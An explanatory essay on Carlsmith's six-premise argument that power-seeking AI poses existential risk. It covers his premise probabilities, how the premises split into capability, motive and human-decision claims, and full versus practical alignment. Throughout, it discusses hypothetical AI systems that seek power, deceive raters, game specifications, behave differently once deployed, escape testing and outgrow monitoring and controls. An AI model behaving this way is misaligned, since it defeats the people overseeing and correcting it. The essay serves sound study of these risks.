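# Capability and motivation premises in the six-premise argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI

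## The six premises and the terms they use

The six-premise argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI describes, step by step, how people could build AI systems and permanently lose control of them. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so people could in principle survive one. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the argument its present form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He made the report public in April 2021 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long, meant for the volume that became Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

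Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Ord had all discussed this worry in books before the report. Carlsmith added a complete argument with a probability for each premise, so that someone who rejects the conclusion can point to the premise they doubt. Some premises concern what AI systems will be able to do, some what they will try to do, and some what people will decide to do about them.

### The background picture

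A looser picture of intelligence and agency informs the premises. Humans built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider because they can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate in ways that other animals can't. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that the human brain marks the upper limit of these abilities, since a brain, unlike a supercomputer, has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. So he expects that people will at some point be able to build agents (systems that pursue objectives, guided by a model of the world) that are much better at these things than humans are, and he calls building them "playing with fire".

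Writers on AI risk often support this picture by comparing humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison only suggestive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will have considerable control over how they train and use AI systems, though perhaps not enough.

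Carlsmith's more specific worry is about power, roughly whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals, such as money, computing hardware or influence. A capable AI agent with the wrong objectives might well try to stop people from correcting it, because correction would get in the way of those objectives. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people intervene. This is why Carlsmith confines the argument to power-seeking and sets aside other ways AI might go badly.

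The six premises also do not require several assumptions that people associate with the topic, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, AI systems that rewrite themselves to become smarter, or one system that comes to dominate the world. He avoids treating AI systems as maximisers of a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes). An objection to any of these older ideas therefore weakens the argument only if it also applies to one of the six premises.

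### The premises and their thresholds

Each premise carries the deadline of 2070, and each one after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The premises use "APS system" for an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In plain words:

1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
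3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
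5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

These thresholds vary widely in precision. Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right; the main arguments don't depend on the date. "Much harder" has no numerical definition. It also compares two kinds of system, so premise 3 could be true even if safe systems were fairly easy to build, as long as tempting but dangerous ones were far easier.

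The $1 trillion in premise 4 is in 2021 dollars and counts all incidents together. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far less than $16 trillion, one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Premise 4 could therefore come true in a world that then recovers, but premise 5 rules out recovery. Someone who expects the AI systems to go on and make a good future could still accept the first five premises and reject premise 6.

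Carlsmith words the premises slightly differently at the end of his report, where he assigns probabilities to them. Premise 2 mentions incentives to build APS systems and drops "deploy". Premise 3 adds that the people in charge may not know which kind of system they have. It also uses the term "practically PS-aligned" for a system that won't engage in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it will in fact receive, whether or not it would on other physically possible inputs.

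### What counts as an APS system

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, bring considerable power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones, so long as together they automate the task almost completely. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, since a system could clear it in a few domains and be poor at everything else. He set it low on purpose, because he wanted a necessary condition for a system to be dangerous rather than a sufficient one. Some APS systems may therefore be too weak to pose much of a threat, which matters when judging premise 5.

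Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies, and so does MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of the game it plays. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify, because each tends towards a certain result without anything like planning. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it follows long, flexible strategies but may not represent the distant consequences of its moves at all.

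A system that merely generates plans is not an agentic planner. Someone might prompt a language model for an excellent business plan and get one, but the model isn't using that plan to choose its own actions in pursuit of its own objectives. (Planning of the relevant kind might still go on inside the model while it produces the text. The text alone wouldn't settle that.)

Under Carlsmith's definitions, a system qualifies if it comes close enough to modelling outcomes and choosing between them for that description to predict its behaviour, whatever algorithm it uses. It doesn't need to have long-term goals, modify itself, or act on the world except by answering questions. It can also consist of several programs. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts what each plan will earn, a third predicts whether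 a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. Together they form a strategically aware agentic planner, although none of the four has the goal of running the company well.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Roughly, it could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only a Go board. Carlsmith thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too. A model like GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict human-written text, might encode enough knowledge about the world, but it would have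 strategic awareness only if it planned with that knowledge.

He identifies these concepts as one of the places where the argument is most likely to mislead. The later premises need versions of planning and awareness strong enough to justify predicting that a system which would gain by seeking power will notice this and act on it. A reader can easily picture a weaker version when asking whether people will build such systems, and the stronger version when asking how the systems will behave. The reader then assigns high probabilities to premises 1 and 4 while thinking of a different kind of machine for each.

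### Misaligned and merely unintended behaviour

Premises 3 and 4 concern only power-seeking that comes from problems with a system's objectives, and AI systems can go wrong for many other reasons. Suppose a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money by buying a share that it wrongly expects to rise. Nobody intended the loss, but the system was trying to do what the designer wanted. Carlsmith would call this behaviour unintended but not misaligned, because he uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that arises from the system's objectives. He compares mistakes like this one to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, which someone very good at the job could also do.

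Carlsmith acknowledges that the distinction isn't sharp. Given the trading system's false belief, the designer would prefer it to be trying to lose money, so in one sense it was trying to do the wrong thing. Calling it aligned depends on a common-sense reading of the combination of objectives and abilities the designer had in mind. If the distinction broke down completely, Carlsmith would be willing to drop the word "alignment" and speak only of unintended behaviour, or just of catastrophic behaviour.

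"Intended" is also imprecise. AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee its every move, but they did intend it to play well. A harder case is a designer who thinks a system will quite likely seize power, doesn't want it to, and releases it anyway. Carlsmith counts the seizure as unintended, while conceding that this isn't especially principled. This choice keeps reckless deployment within the argument. Otherwise, premise 4 would not cover a company that knew the danger and went ahead. The argument still excludes cases where AI systems do as they are told and hand power to the wrong people.

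### The probabilities and their product

Carlsmith gives each premise a conditional credence: his degree of belief in it on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. Writing $P(B \mid A)$ for the probability of B given A, the probability that all six premises hold is

$$P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times \cdots \times P(6 \mid 1,\dots,5).$$

His figures from April 2021, with the product worked out as it goes along, are these:

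| Premise | Credence, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% comes to about 5%.

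Each probability in the middle column is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 65% beside premise 4 is the probability that AI power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if APS systems are already feasible, the incentives are strong, and safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. The overall probability that the first four premises all come true is 13.5%. Someone who thinks disempowerment very unlikely overall can still put a high number on premise 5, because that number is conditional on trillion-dollar failures having already occurred.

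Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. The product of the premises' probabilities is also a lower bound, even for this one kind of catastrophe, since AI systems could disempower humanity without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

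In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, and he gave the same figure again in March 2023. He left the six original credences in the report unchanged, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. The changes needn't have been large, since raising his credences in premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% and keeping the other four the same gives 11.6%.

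Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers, forecasters and others to review the report and give their own probabilities, and it published twelve of the reviews. It later funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask nearly the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

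## Sorting the premises into claims about ability, motive and human decisions

Someone who gives premise 5 a probability of only 40% may doubt that AI systems will be strong enough to disempower humanity, or may think they will be but expect people to stop them in time. Different evidence bears on these two doubts, so it helps to separate the argument's claims by kind.

A capability claim is about what an AI system can do, alone or against human resistance, for example that it could break into a bank's computers. A disposition claim is about what the system would try to do in given circumstances, for example that it would break into the bank if it needed money and expected to get away with it. A decision claim is about what people will choose to build, deploy, permit or correct, such as whether the bank will connect the system to its payment network.

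Carlsmith doesn't label his premises as claims about ability, motive or human decisions, and nearly all of them combine more than one kind. A good way to identify which kinds of claim a premise contains is to ask what could make it false.

### What each premise contains

Premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems and afford them, requires more than advanced capability, which is the only one of the three APS properties that measures how much a system can achieve. Carlsmith adds agentic planning and strategic awareness to pick out the systems to which arguments about the usefulness of power apply. A program could design drugs better than any chemist without making plans of its own. It would bring power to whoever ran it, but it would have no objectives that more power could serve. Progress in drug design or hacking alone is therefore not enough to make premise 1 true. Planning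 and strategic awareness are still abilities, though, and a system could have both without ever wanting power.

Premise 2 is about people's reasons for building APS systems, which are not quite the same as their decisions. People can have reasons to do something and still decide against it. They have held back from cloning humans, and Carlsmith thinks they did so mainly on ethical grounds. He also uses "incentives" very broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fire-resistant one. Similarly, there are incentives to build APS systems if planning and strategic awareness are useful, if the most efficient training methods happen to produce these abilities, or if they are hard to keep out of any sufficiently sophisticated system.

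Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, so his main doubt about premise 2 is technical. He assumes that people will want to automate tasks like research and strategy, and the 20% probability he gives to the premise being false comes mostly from the possibility that machines can do these tasks without planning or strategic awareness. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need from the abilities humans use for the same task. Premise 2 is therefore about human incentives but depends largely on what certain tasks require.

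Premise 3 compares two engineering problems. None of the three kinds of claim quite covers how well engineers can solve them, because the ability involved belongs to people rather than AI systems. The descriptions of the problems also involve motive and human decisions. Whether a system would seek power in unintended ways is a question of motive, and whether it is attractive enough to deploy depends on what people are willing to release.

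Premise 3 could therefore be false for several reasons. Engineers might learn to control objectives well. Dangerous systems might misbehave so openly in tests that nobody wants them. Regulation and legal liability might make companies unwilling to deploy anything doubtful. Carlsmith mentions all of these when he explains his 40% estimate. A strict liability law could therefore help make premise 3 false without making a safe system any easier to build.

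For premise 4 to be true, people have to deploy APS systems, the systems have to encounter inputs that lead them to seek power, and together they have to be capable of more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting it are just as mixed. Two concern human decisions, since people may respond well to earlier and smaller failures, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent losses of this size. He adds that the systems may care only about the near future, which is a matter of disposition, or have limited capabilities. A system might also be deployed without anyone choosing to release it, if it breaks out of its test environment and gains influence in the world. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment". People would still have decided whether to build the system and how closely to guard it.

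Premise 5 depends on both what AI systems can do and what people do to stop them. A system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its time, which may include other AI systems. AI capabilities could therefore grow a great deal without making premise 5 more likely, if defences improved as fast. People could also recall products or ban them, or they could decide that correction isn't worth it and let the systems keep the power they have gained. Premise 5 also depends partly on the systems' motives. Carlsmith points out that a system which seeks power won't necessarily use every means of getting it, since its developers might have trained it not to harm people directly while missing its other tendencies.

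Premise 6 is a value judgement about the future that would follow human disempowerment. It usually also rests on a prediction about motives, because the value of that future depends on what the AI systems would do with it. Someone can reject premise 6 because they believe that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same good objectives, which is a disposition claim. Someone else might agree with Carlsmith about what the systems would do but still think the result good because the systems would be conscious and happy.

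| Premise | Capability | Disposition | Decision | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | High performance, planning, strategic awareness | None, but planning and awareness prepare for later claims about motive | None | Cost |
| 2. Strong incentives | Whether valuable tasks need planning and awareness | None | Reasons to build, though not yet a choice | What training methods produce |
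| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | None directly | Whether a system would seek power on the inputs it meets | Whether people would find it attractive to deploy | How difficult each kind of system is for engineers |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Enough ability to do the damage | Actual attempts to gain power | Deployment, and the response to earlier failures | Which inputs the systems happen to meet |
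| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | AI abilities relative to human defences | Which means the systems are willing to use | Whether people contain and correct the systems | None |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | None | What the systems would do with the future | None | How good that future would be |

Four of the six premises include a claim about disposition, but each combines it with another kind of claim. Carlsmith gives no separate probability for the claim that an APS system with faulty objectives would seek power. His 40% for premise 3 also depends on engineering and on what people would be willing to deploy, so a reader can't infer his view of AI motives from it.

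### Hard cases

A system might be able to seize a lot of power and never try. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns, A and B. A fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to take over more computers or stop engineers from removing it. Now suppose it is an APS system. It understands that more computing power would help it supply town A, and it could obtain some. If it still never tries, it seems easy to classify as having the capability without the disposition.

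But there could be several reasons it doesn't try. It may never consider such plans. It may consider them but reject them because they score badly by its own criteria. Or it may be waiting for a better opportunity, in which case it has the disposition after all. An engineer who had only watched the grid run normally couldn't tell which was true. Carlsmith thinks the difference between never considering a plan and rejecting it is itself blurred. He accepts that a system could consistently overlook power that would serve its objectives, but he thinks training one to do so would be "a delicate dance".

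The opposite case is a system that shows a disposition to seek power but lacks the capability to succeed. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory notices and shuts it down. Incidents like this can serve as warning shots, meaning harmful but recoverable failures that alert people in time.

A failed attempt is also evidence of poor judgement, however, and judgement is a capability. As systems get better at predicting what people will catch, they may stop making attempts that would fail, even though their objectives haven't changed. This improvement in capability would look the same as an improvement in motive. Carlsmith worries that people would then conclude that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence and that progress had fixed it.

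The hardest case to sort is a system that is harmless only because it lacks the opportunity to do harm. Carlsmith compares it to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob doesn't steal because his client pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and because the law gives him further reasons not to. He isn't disposed to steal under these controls, but he might be if he could get into the account unnoticed. If he becomes a better hacker, the client's precautions may fail even though his motives haven't changed.

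So a claim about a system's disposition is incomplete without the circumstances it applies to. In premise 3, these are the inputs the system will actually meet. People choose many of those inputs when they decide where to use the system and what to let it control, and the system's abilities determine which inputs offer a real chance of gaining power. Even the motive part of premise 3 therefore depends on capability and human decisions.

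### Other ways to divide the argument

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, mainly to check whether the number of stages had biased his estimate. The premises are that APS systems will be feasible (65%), that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that are attractive to deploy (35%), and that deployed systems of the dangerous kind will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also rewrites both the long and the short version as claims that things will go well, which reverses each premise but divides the argument in the same places.

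The short version has no premise about incentives, and this reveals something about premise 3. Carlsmith gives 35% instead of 40% to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build, because he no longer assumes strong incentives. Without them, he thinks, a dangerous system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy. His figures imply how much less. If $x$ is his credence in the claim when APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, then

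$$0.35 = 0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times x,$$

which gives $x = 0.15$. He never states this number, and he rounded the figures behind it, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a fall from 40% to about 15% is large for a premise that sounds as if it were about engineering. It shows how much of premise 3 depends on demand.

The short version has the drawback that its last premise combines nearly everything that happens after people have learned to build the systems. Two people could both give that premise a probability of 20%, one because she expects governments to intervene early and the other because he expects the systems to be too weak. The six-premise version at least separates damage from disempowerment, and disempowerment from catastrophe.

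In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Rose Hadshar divides the claims about motive more finely than Carlsmith does. Her table has four main steps: preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Because misalignment and power-seeking are separate steps, someone can accept that AI systems will have the wrong goals and still deny that they will seek power. Carlsmith discusses that possibility at length, but his premises 3 and 4 combine the two as misaligned power-seeking.

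She also distinguishes two ways a system could acquire the wrong goals. In specification gaming, it learns the goal its designers specified, but they specified it badly. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differs from it in use. Separating these claims shows that the evidence for them differs in strength, which Carlsmith's single probability for premise 3 can't show. In 2023, Hadshar found strong empirical evidence for specification gaming but few examples of goal misgeneralisation, and those were open to other interpretations. The case for power-seeking rested mostly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs.

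Her division also has mixed categories. She puts the preconditions under the heading that AI systems will be "sufficiently capable", but one of them, goal-directedness, means pursuing goals consistently over long periods. That is at least partly a claim about disposition, and Carlsmith leaves long-term goals out of his definition of agentic planning. Another precondition is situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This is different from understanding what power would do for it.

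The examples aren't always easy to sort either. Language models often state falsehoods, and one researcher Hadshar interviewed said it is a matter of judgement whether to call this specification gaming or a simple failure of capability.

Her table leaves out human choice. It has no row for incentives or deployment, although both affect whether her later steps happen. She does raise deployment when discussing specification gaming, where she notes that the faults would have to be subtle enough for people to use the system in high-stakes settings anyway. But the table doesn't show policymakers where a law could prevent one of the steps.

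*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats human choice as a separate step. It makes separate claims that AI systems may be inclined to seek power, that they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people might create them without enough safeguards. These claims roughly correspond to disposition, capability and decision. The second is only partly about capability, though, because whether AI systems could succeed also depends on the people resisting them.

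Carlsmith later analyzed the motivation side in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), asking what must be true of a system for it to be rational for that system to seek power. In the 2025 essay, he concedes that some of his earlier work left the idea that power helps with most goals "too amorphous". An AI may have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to.

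Carlsmith sorts the conditions for power-seeking into three groups. The conditions on agency are that the system can plan, that planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand, that it carries out its plans, and that it considers plans for seeking power. The conditions on motivation are that it cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. The third group concerns the AI's own incentives, whereas the incentives in premise 2 are people's. These incentives favour seeking power if the system's best plan for doing so is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative.

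Carlsmith illustrates the comparison with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. If she succeeds she gets about $10 million, but she will have to leave her normal life behind and live under another name. She thinks her chances are even. He presents the factors in a diagram, and an inequality can express roughly the same comparison. She steals if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S.$$

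Here $p$ is her chance of success and $A$ is how much she values the money, given the life she would then have to lead. $I$ is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take, $F$ is how much she dislikes failing, and $S$ is how satisfied she is with keeping her job. Suppose that, on her own scale, $A$ is 10, $I$ is 2, $F$ is 4 and $S$ is 1. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 2, so she steals. If the company improves its security and her chance falls to 30%, the left side drops to −0.4, so she keeps her job.

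Her motives did not change, only her chance of success, which depends on her skill and the company's defences. The framework therefore shows how capability and circumstances affect what an agent tries to do, as well as whether it succeeds. It also allows for two kinds of precaution, which Carlsmith calls motivation control (shaping what a system wants) and option control (shaping what it can do). He thinks people have focused too much on extreme forms of each, such as an AI that nobody would need to restrain, and too little on combinations of the two.

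The inequality also shows that the more capable an AI is assumed to be, the weaker the motive it needs to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments often imagine an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many different routes. Then $p$ is close to 1, so fear of failure hardly matters. $I$ shrinks too, because the system can probably find a route that it doesn't mind taking. Even a slight preference for having taken over, with $A$ just above $S$, would then be enough. If takeover is difficult, the system has to want it much more. So a sceptic who says that AI systems wouldn't want power badly enough may really be disagreeing about how easily they could get it.

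In a comment on the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett wrote that the framework seemed to miss his main reason for worrying less than others do, which starts from the drawbacks of taking over the world by violence. The inequality can account for such drawbacks, since a violent takeover could damage the prize or require things that the system would rather not do. But it doesn't determine how serious they would be, which is presumably what Barnett and his opponents disagree about.

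The framework covers human decisions in much less detail than the six premises do. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, largely because companies want AI employees and assistants that can carry out long projects. Premise 2 therefore returns as a supporting argument, without a probability of its own. The framework also ends at the system's choice to seek power, so it doesn't cover whether people would correct the system afterwards or how bad it would be if the system succeeded.

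## Full and practical alignment: behaviour relative to circumstances

Premise 3 concerns only practical PS-alignment (power-seeking alignment), which covers the inputs a system will in fact receive. A system can therefore meet this standard even if it would seize power under conditions that never arise. Carlsmith also defines a stricter standard, full PS-alignment, which requires that no physically possible input would lead the system to engage in misaligned power-seeking.

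### Two sets of inputs

Carlsmith uses "input" to mean information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as text typed into a language model. Editing a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, doesn't count as an input. He compares the system to a soldier, who can be loyal even if brain surgery could make them disloyal.

The set of physically possible inputs is enormous. Carlsmith would include a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. A fully aligned system could still make terrible mistakes on such inputs, as long as the mistakes didn't come from its objectives. For example, if a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips builds a second machine with the same goal, the second is fully aligned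 with the first even if, in some situations, its efforts would reduce the number of paperclips or destroy its maker.

Sets make the relation between the two standards precise. Let $P$ be the set of all physically possible inputs and $D$ the set of inputs the system will in fact receive. Let $B$ be the system's "bad inputs", which is Carlsmith's name for those on which it seeks power in misaligned ways. Then

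$$\text{full PS-alignment: } B \cap P = \varnothing, \qquad \text{practical PS-alignment: } B \cap D = \varnothing.$$

Everything the system receives is physically possible, so $D$ lies inside $P$. A system with no bad inputs in $P$ has none in $D$, so full PS-alignment implies practical PS-alignment. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system may have bad inputs that it never receives.

Carlsmith also defines full and practical alignment for misaligned behaviour in general. The electrical grid system in his example isn't fully aligned, because it neglects town B during certain storms. It would still be fully PS-aligned if no possible input led it to seek power for the sake of town A. Carlsmith separately discusses whether systems with faulty objectives would usually seek power, under the name of instrumental convergence.

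### The contractor under different conditions

Carlsmith's example of Bob, the contractor, is easy to extend. Suppose Bob has no scruples about theft and spends a year maintaining a client's computers, where an auditor would catch any theft and make it cost him more than he gained. His skill and his opportunities could differ in several ways:

| Bob's skill and situation | Can he get into the account? | Would the auditor catch him? | Does he steal? |
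|---|---|---|---|
| As hired | No | Yes | No |
| He is a better hacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| He is a better hacker and can hide his tracks | Yes | No | Yes |
| His skill is as hired, but the client lends him the password while the auditor is away | Yes | No | Yes |
| He can hack and hide his tracks, but the client keeps the account offline | No | No | No |

Bob wants the same thing in every row. If theft stands in for misaligned power-seeking, he is practically PS-aligned in the three rows where he doesn't steal, but not in the other two. He isn't fully PS-aligned in any row, because a client could always hand him the password and dismiss the auditor.

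The practical standard is stricter than it may sound because it covers everything that will happen during the job. If Bob learns to hide evidence of theft in June and steals in July, he wasn't practically PS-aligned in January either, although nobody watching him then could have known.

How he acquires the skill also matters. If he learns to hack from manuals he reads at work, the manuals are inputs, and Carlsmith counts a system as less than fully aligned if some possible input would improve its abilities in a way that led to misaligned behaviour. If a surgeon implanted the skill, that would be more like a developer retraining an AI system or giving it more computing resources. Carlsmith treats the effects of such changes as a separate problem, so a system could be fully PS-aligned before an upgrade and not afterwards.

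### Other meanings of alignment

Many people use "alignment" to describe only an AI's motives. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, which became known as intent alignment. An assistant who buys his employer apples because he thinks she likes them is aligned in this sense, even if she prefers oranges. Christiano writes that more knowledge or ability would make the assistant better at his job but wouldn't make him more aligned. He also doesn't count locking an AI in a secure box as alignment, because this manages the AI's different preferences without changing them.

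Bob works for his own gain, so he isn't intent-aligned in any row of the table, yet he is practically PS-aligned in three of them. The two standards can also diverge in the other direction, as when a devoted assistant takes over his employer's accounts because he wrongly believes she would want him to. Under Carlsmith's definitions, this seems to be a mistake rather than misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith considers intent alignment a promising route to full alignment but doesn't assume that designers have to take it.

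PS-alignment also requires much less than sharing human values. A cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's politics or her taste in romantic partners. It could be fully aligned if it shut down safely, or asked someone for guidance, whenever it met a situation its designers hadn't planned for.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposed that designers imagine their AI suddenly knows all facts and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are confident that it will never have such powers. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software. The engineers would fix the fault even if no such alignment was due for a century. An AI could pass this "omni test" without using unlimited power well, for example by noticing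 that something strange had happened and suspending itself.

Bob clearly fails a test of how an agent would behave with unlimited power, since he would take the money. Full alignment is a different standard because it varies the system's inputs but not its abilities, apart from anything it could learn from those inputs. Carlsmith doubts that the idea of an agent's omnipotent version is clear enough to base a test on. He doesn't think there is a single "omnipotent Coca-Cola company", for example, or a single omnipotent version of his mother's dog. He would rather ask how a particular method of improving a system would change its behaviour.

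This objection applies to the thought experiment more than to Yudkowsky's reason for proposing it. He thinks designers can't be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's abilities, so they shouldn't make safety depend on that limit. He would still accept precautions like putting the computer in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but only as a backup for a system designed not to want unapproved contact with the outside world.

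### Controlling objectives, capabilities and circumstances

Carlsmith divides the task of achieving practical PS-alignment into two parts. Designers have to give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs $X$. They and other decision-makers then have to restrict the system to inputs from $X$. In symbols,

$$B \cap X = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad D \subseteq X,$$

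which together guarantee that the system receives no bad inputs. The larger $X$ is, the less people have to restrict what the system meets. For Bob, $X$ contains the situations in which the account is out of reach or the auditor would catch him. A more honest contractor would have a larger $X$, and the client could worry less about passwords.

People can work on a system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances, and each becomes harder to control as the system grows more capable.

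Better objectives would enlarge $X$ most directly. Developers usually have to shape objectives through a proxy for what they want, such as human ratings. When developers used human ratings to train a robot hand to grasp an object, it learned only to look to the raters as if it was grasping. A more capable system can find ways to earn high ratings that its raters would never think of, and may deceive them about what it is doing. Even a perfect measure of success can produce the wrong objective. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

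It wouldn't be enough for the system to understand what people want. A highly capable system could know exactly what its trainers mean by good behaviour, just as Bob knows that his client doesn't want him to steal, and still behave well only because they reward it.

Developers might also aim for kinds of objectives that give a system less reason to seek power. A system whose objectives concern only the near future gains nothing from a plan that takes years to work. But a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, and companies will want AI for long-term work such as running factories and managing long scientific projects.

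Limiting a system's capabilities makes it easier to predict and gives it fewer chances to gain power. It also gives the system more reason to cooperate with people, because it has fewer other ways to get what it wants. One way to limit capabilities is to build specialised systems. A system excellent at cancer research but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised systems can still be dangerous. One skilled only at hacking could copy itself onto many computers, and one skilled only at science could design a biological virus.

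A system that keeps learning while it works may also outgrow the limits on its abilities. Developers could freeze its weights, but they may want it to learn on the job. They also have strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable, so an alignment method that works only below some level of ability may soon be obsolete. Carlsmith considers using fairly advanced, well-behaved systems to discover better methods, but he warns that those systems might not have an adequate plan either.

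Control over circumstances can limit a system's options, as the locked account does for Bob, or change its incentives, as the auditor does. Developers can likewise keep an AI off the internet, monitor it, or reward it for cooperating. These controls work only if they are strong enough for the system's level of skill, and people may not notice when they no longer are. Security and monitoring therefore have to improve as AI systems do. Carlsmith suggests that other AI systems could help with this, either because they are practically PS-aligned themselves or because they lack planning or strategic awareness.

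Testing has a similar weakness. Good behaviour in tests would be a reliable guide if a system met the same kinds of input in use, but Carlsmith thinks this will be very difficult, if not impossible, to ensure for strategically aware systems. The world changes, partly because of what the system does. Deployment also gives the system more influence than it had in testing, and a sophisticated system might recognise the difference. The client would learn very little from seeing Bob behave perfectly for a month with an empty account.

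### Why motives alone can't settle premise 3

Carlsmith finds practical PS-alignment harder to reason about in the abstract than full PS-alignment because it is "a much more flexible and contingent property". Estimating premise 3 therefore requires assumptions about APS systems' capabilities as well as their motivations. The definition of an APS system sets a fairly low minimum level of capability and no maximum.

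Two readers who agree about the objectives that AI systems will have could still give very different probabilities to premise 3 if they disagree about what those systems will be able to do. Suppose Alice imagines systems that are slightly better at hacking than the best humans, in a world where banks use similar systems for defence. David imagines systems that can get past any defence. Alice may expect the systems to seek power rarely, because they will seldom have a good opportunity, while David expects the same objectives to lead to theft.

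Premise 5, that AI systems will disempower nearly all of humanity, depends on the same assumption. Weak systems would find fewer opportunities worth taking, which makes premise 3 less likely, and would struggle to overpower people, which makes premise 5 less likely. A reader who imagines weak systems for premise 3 and strong ones for premise 5 is multiplying probabilities from two different scenarios.

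### Whether a contained system is aligned

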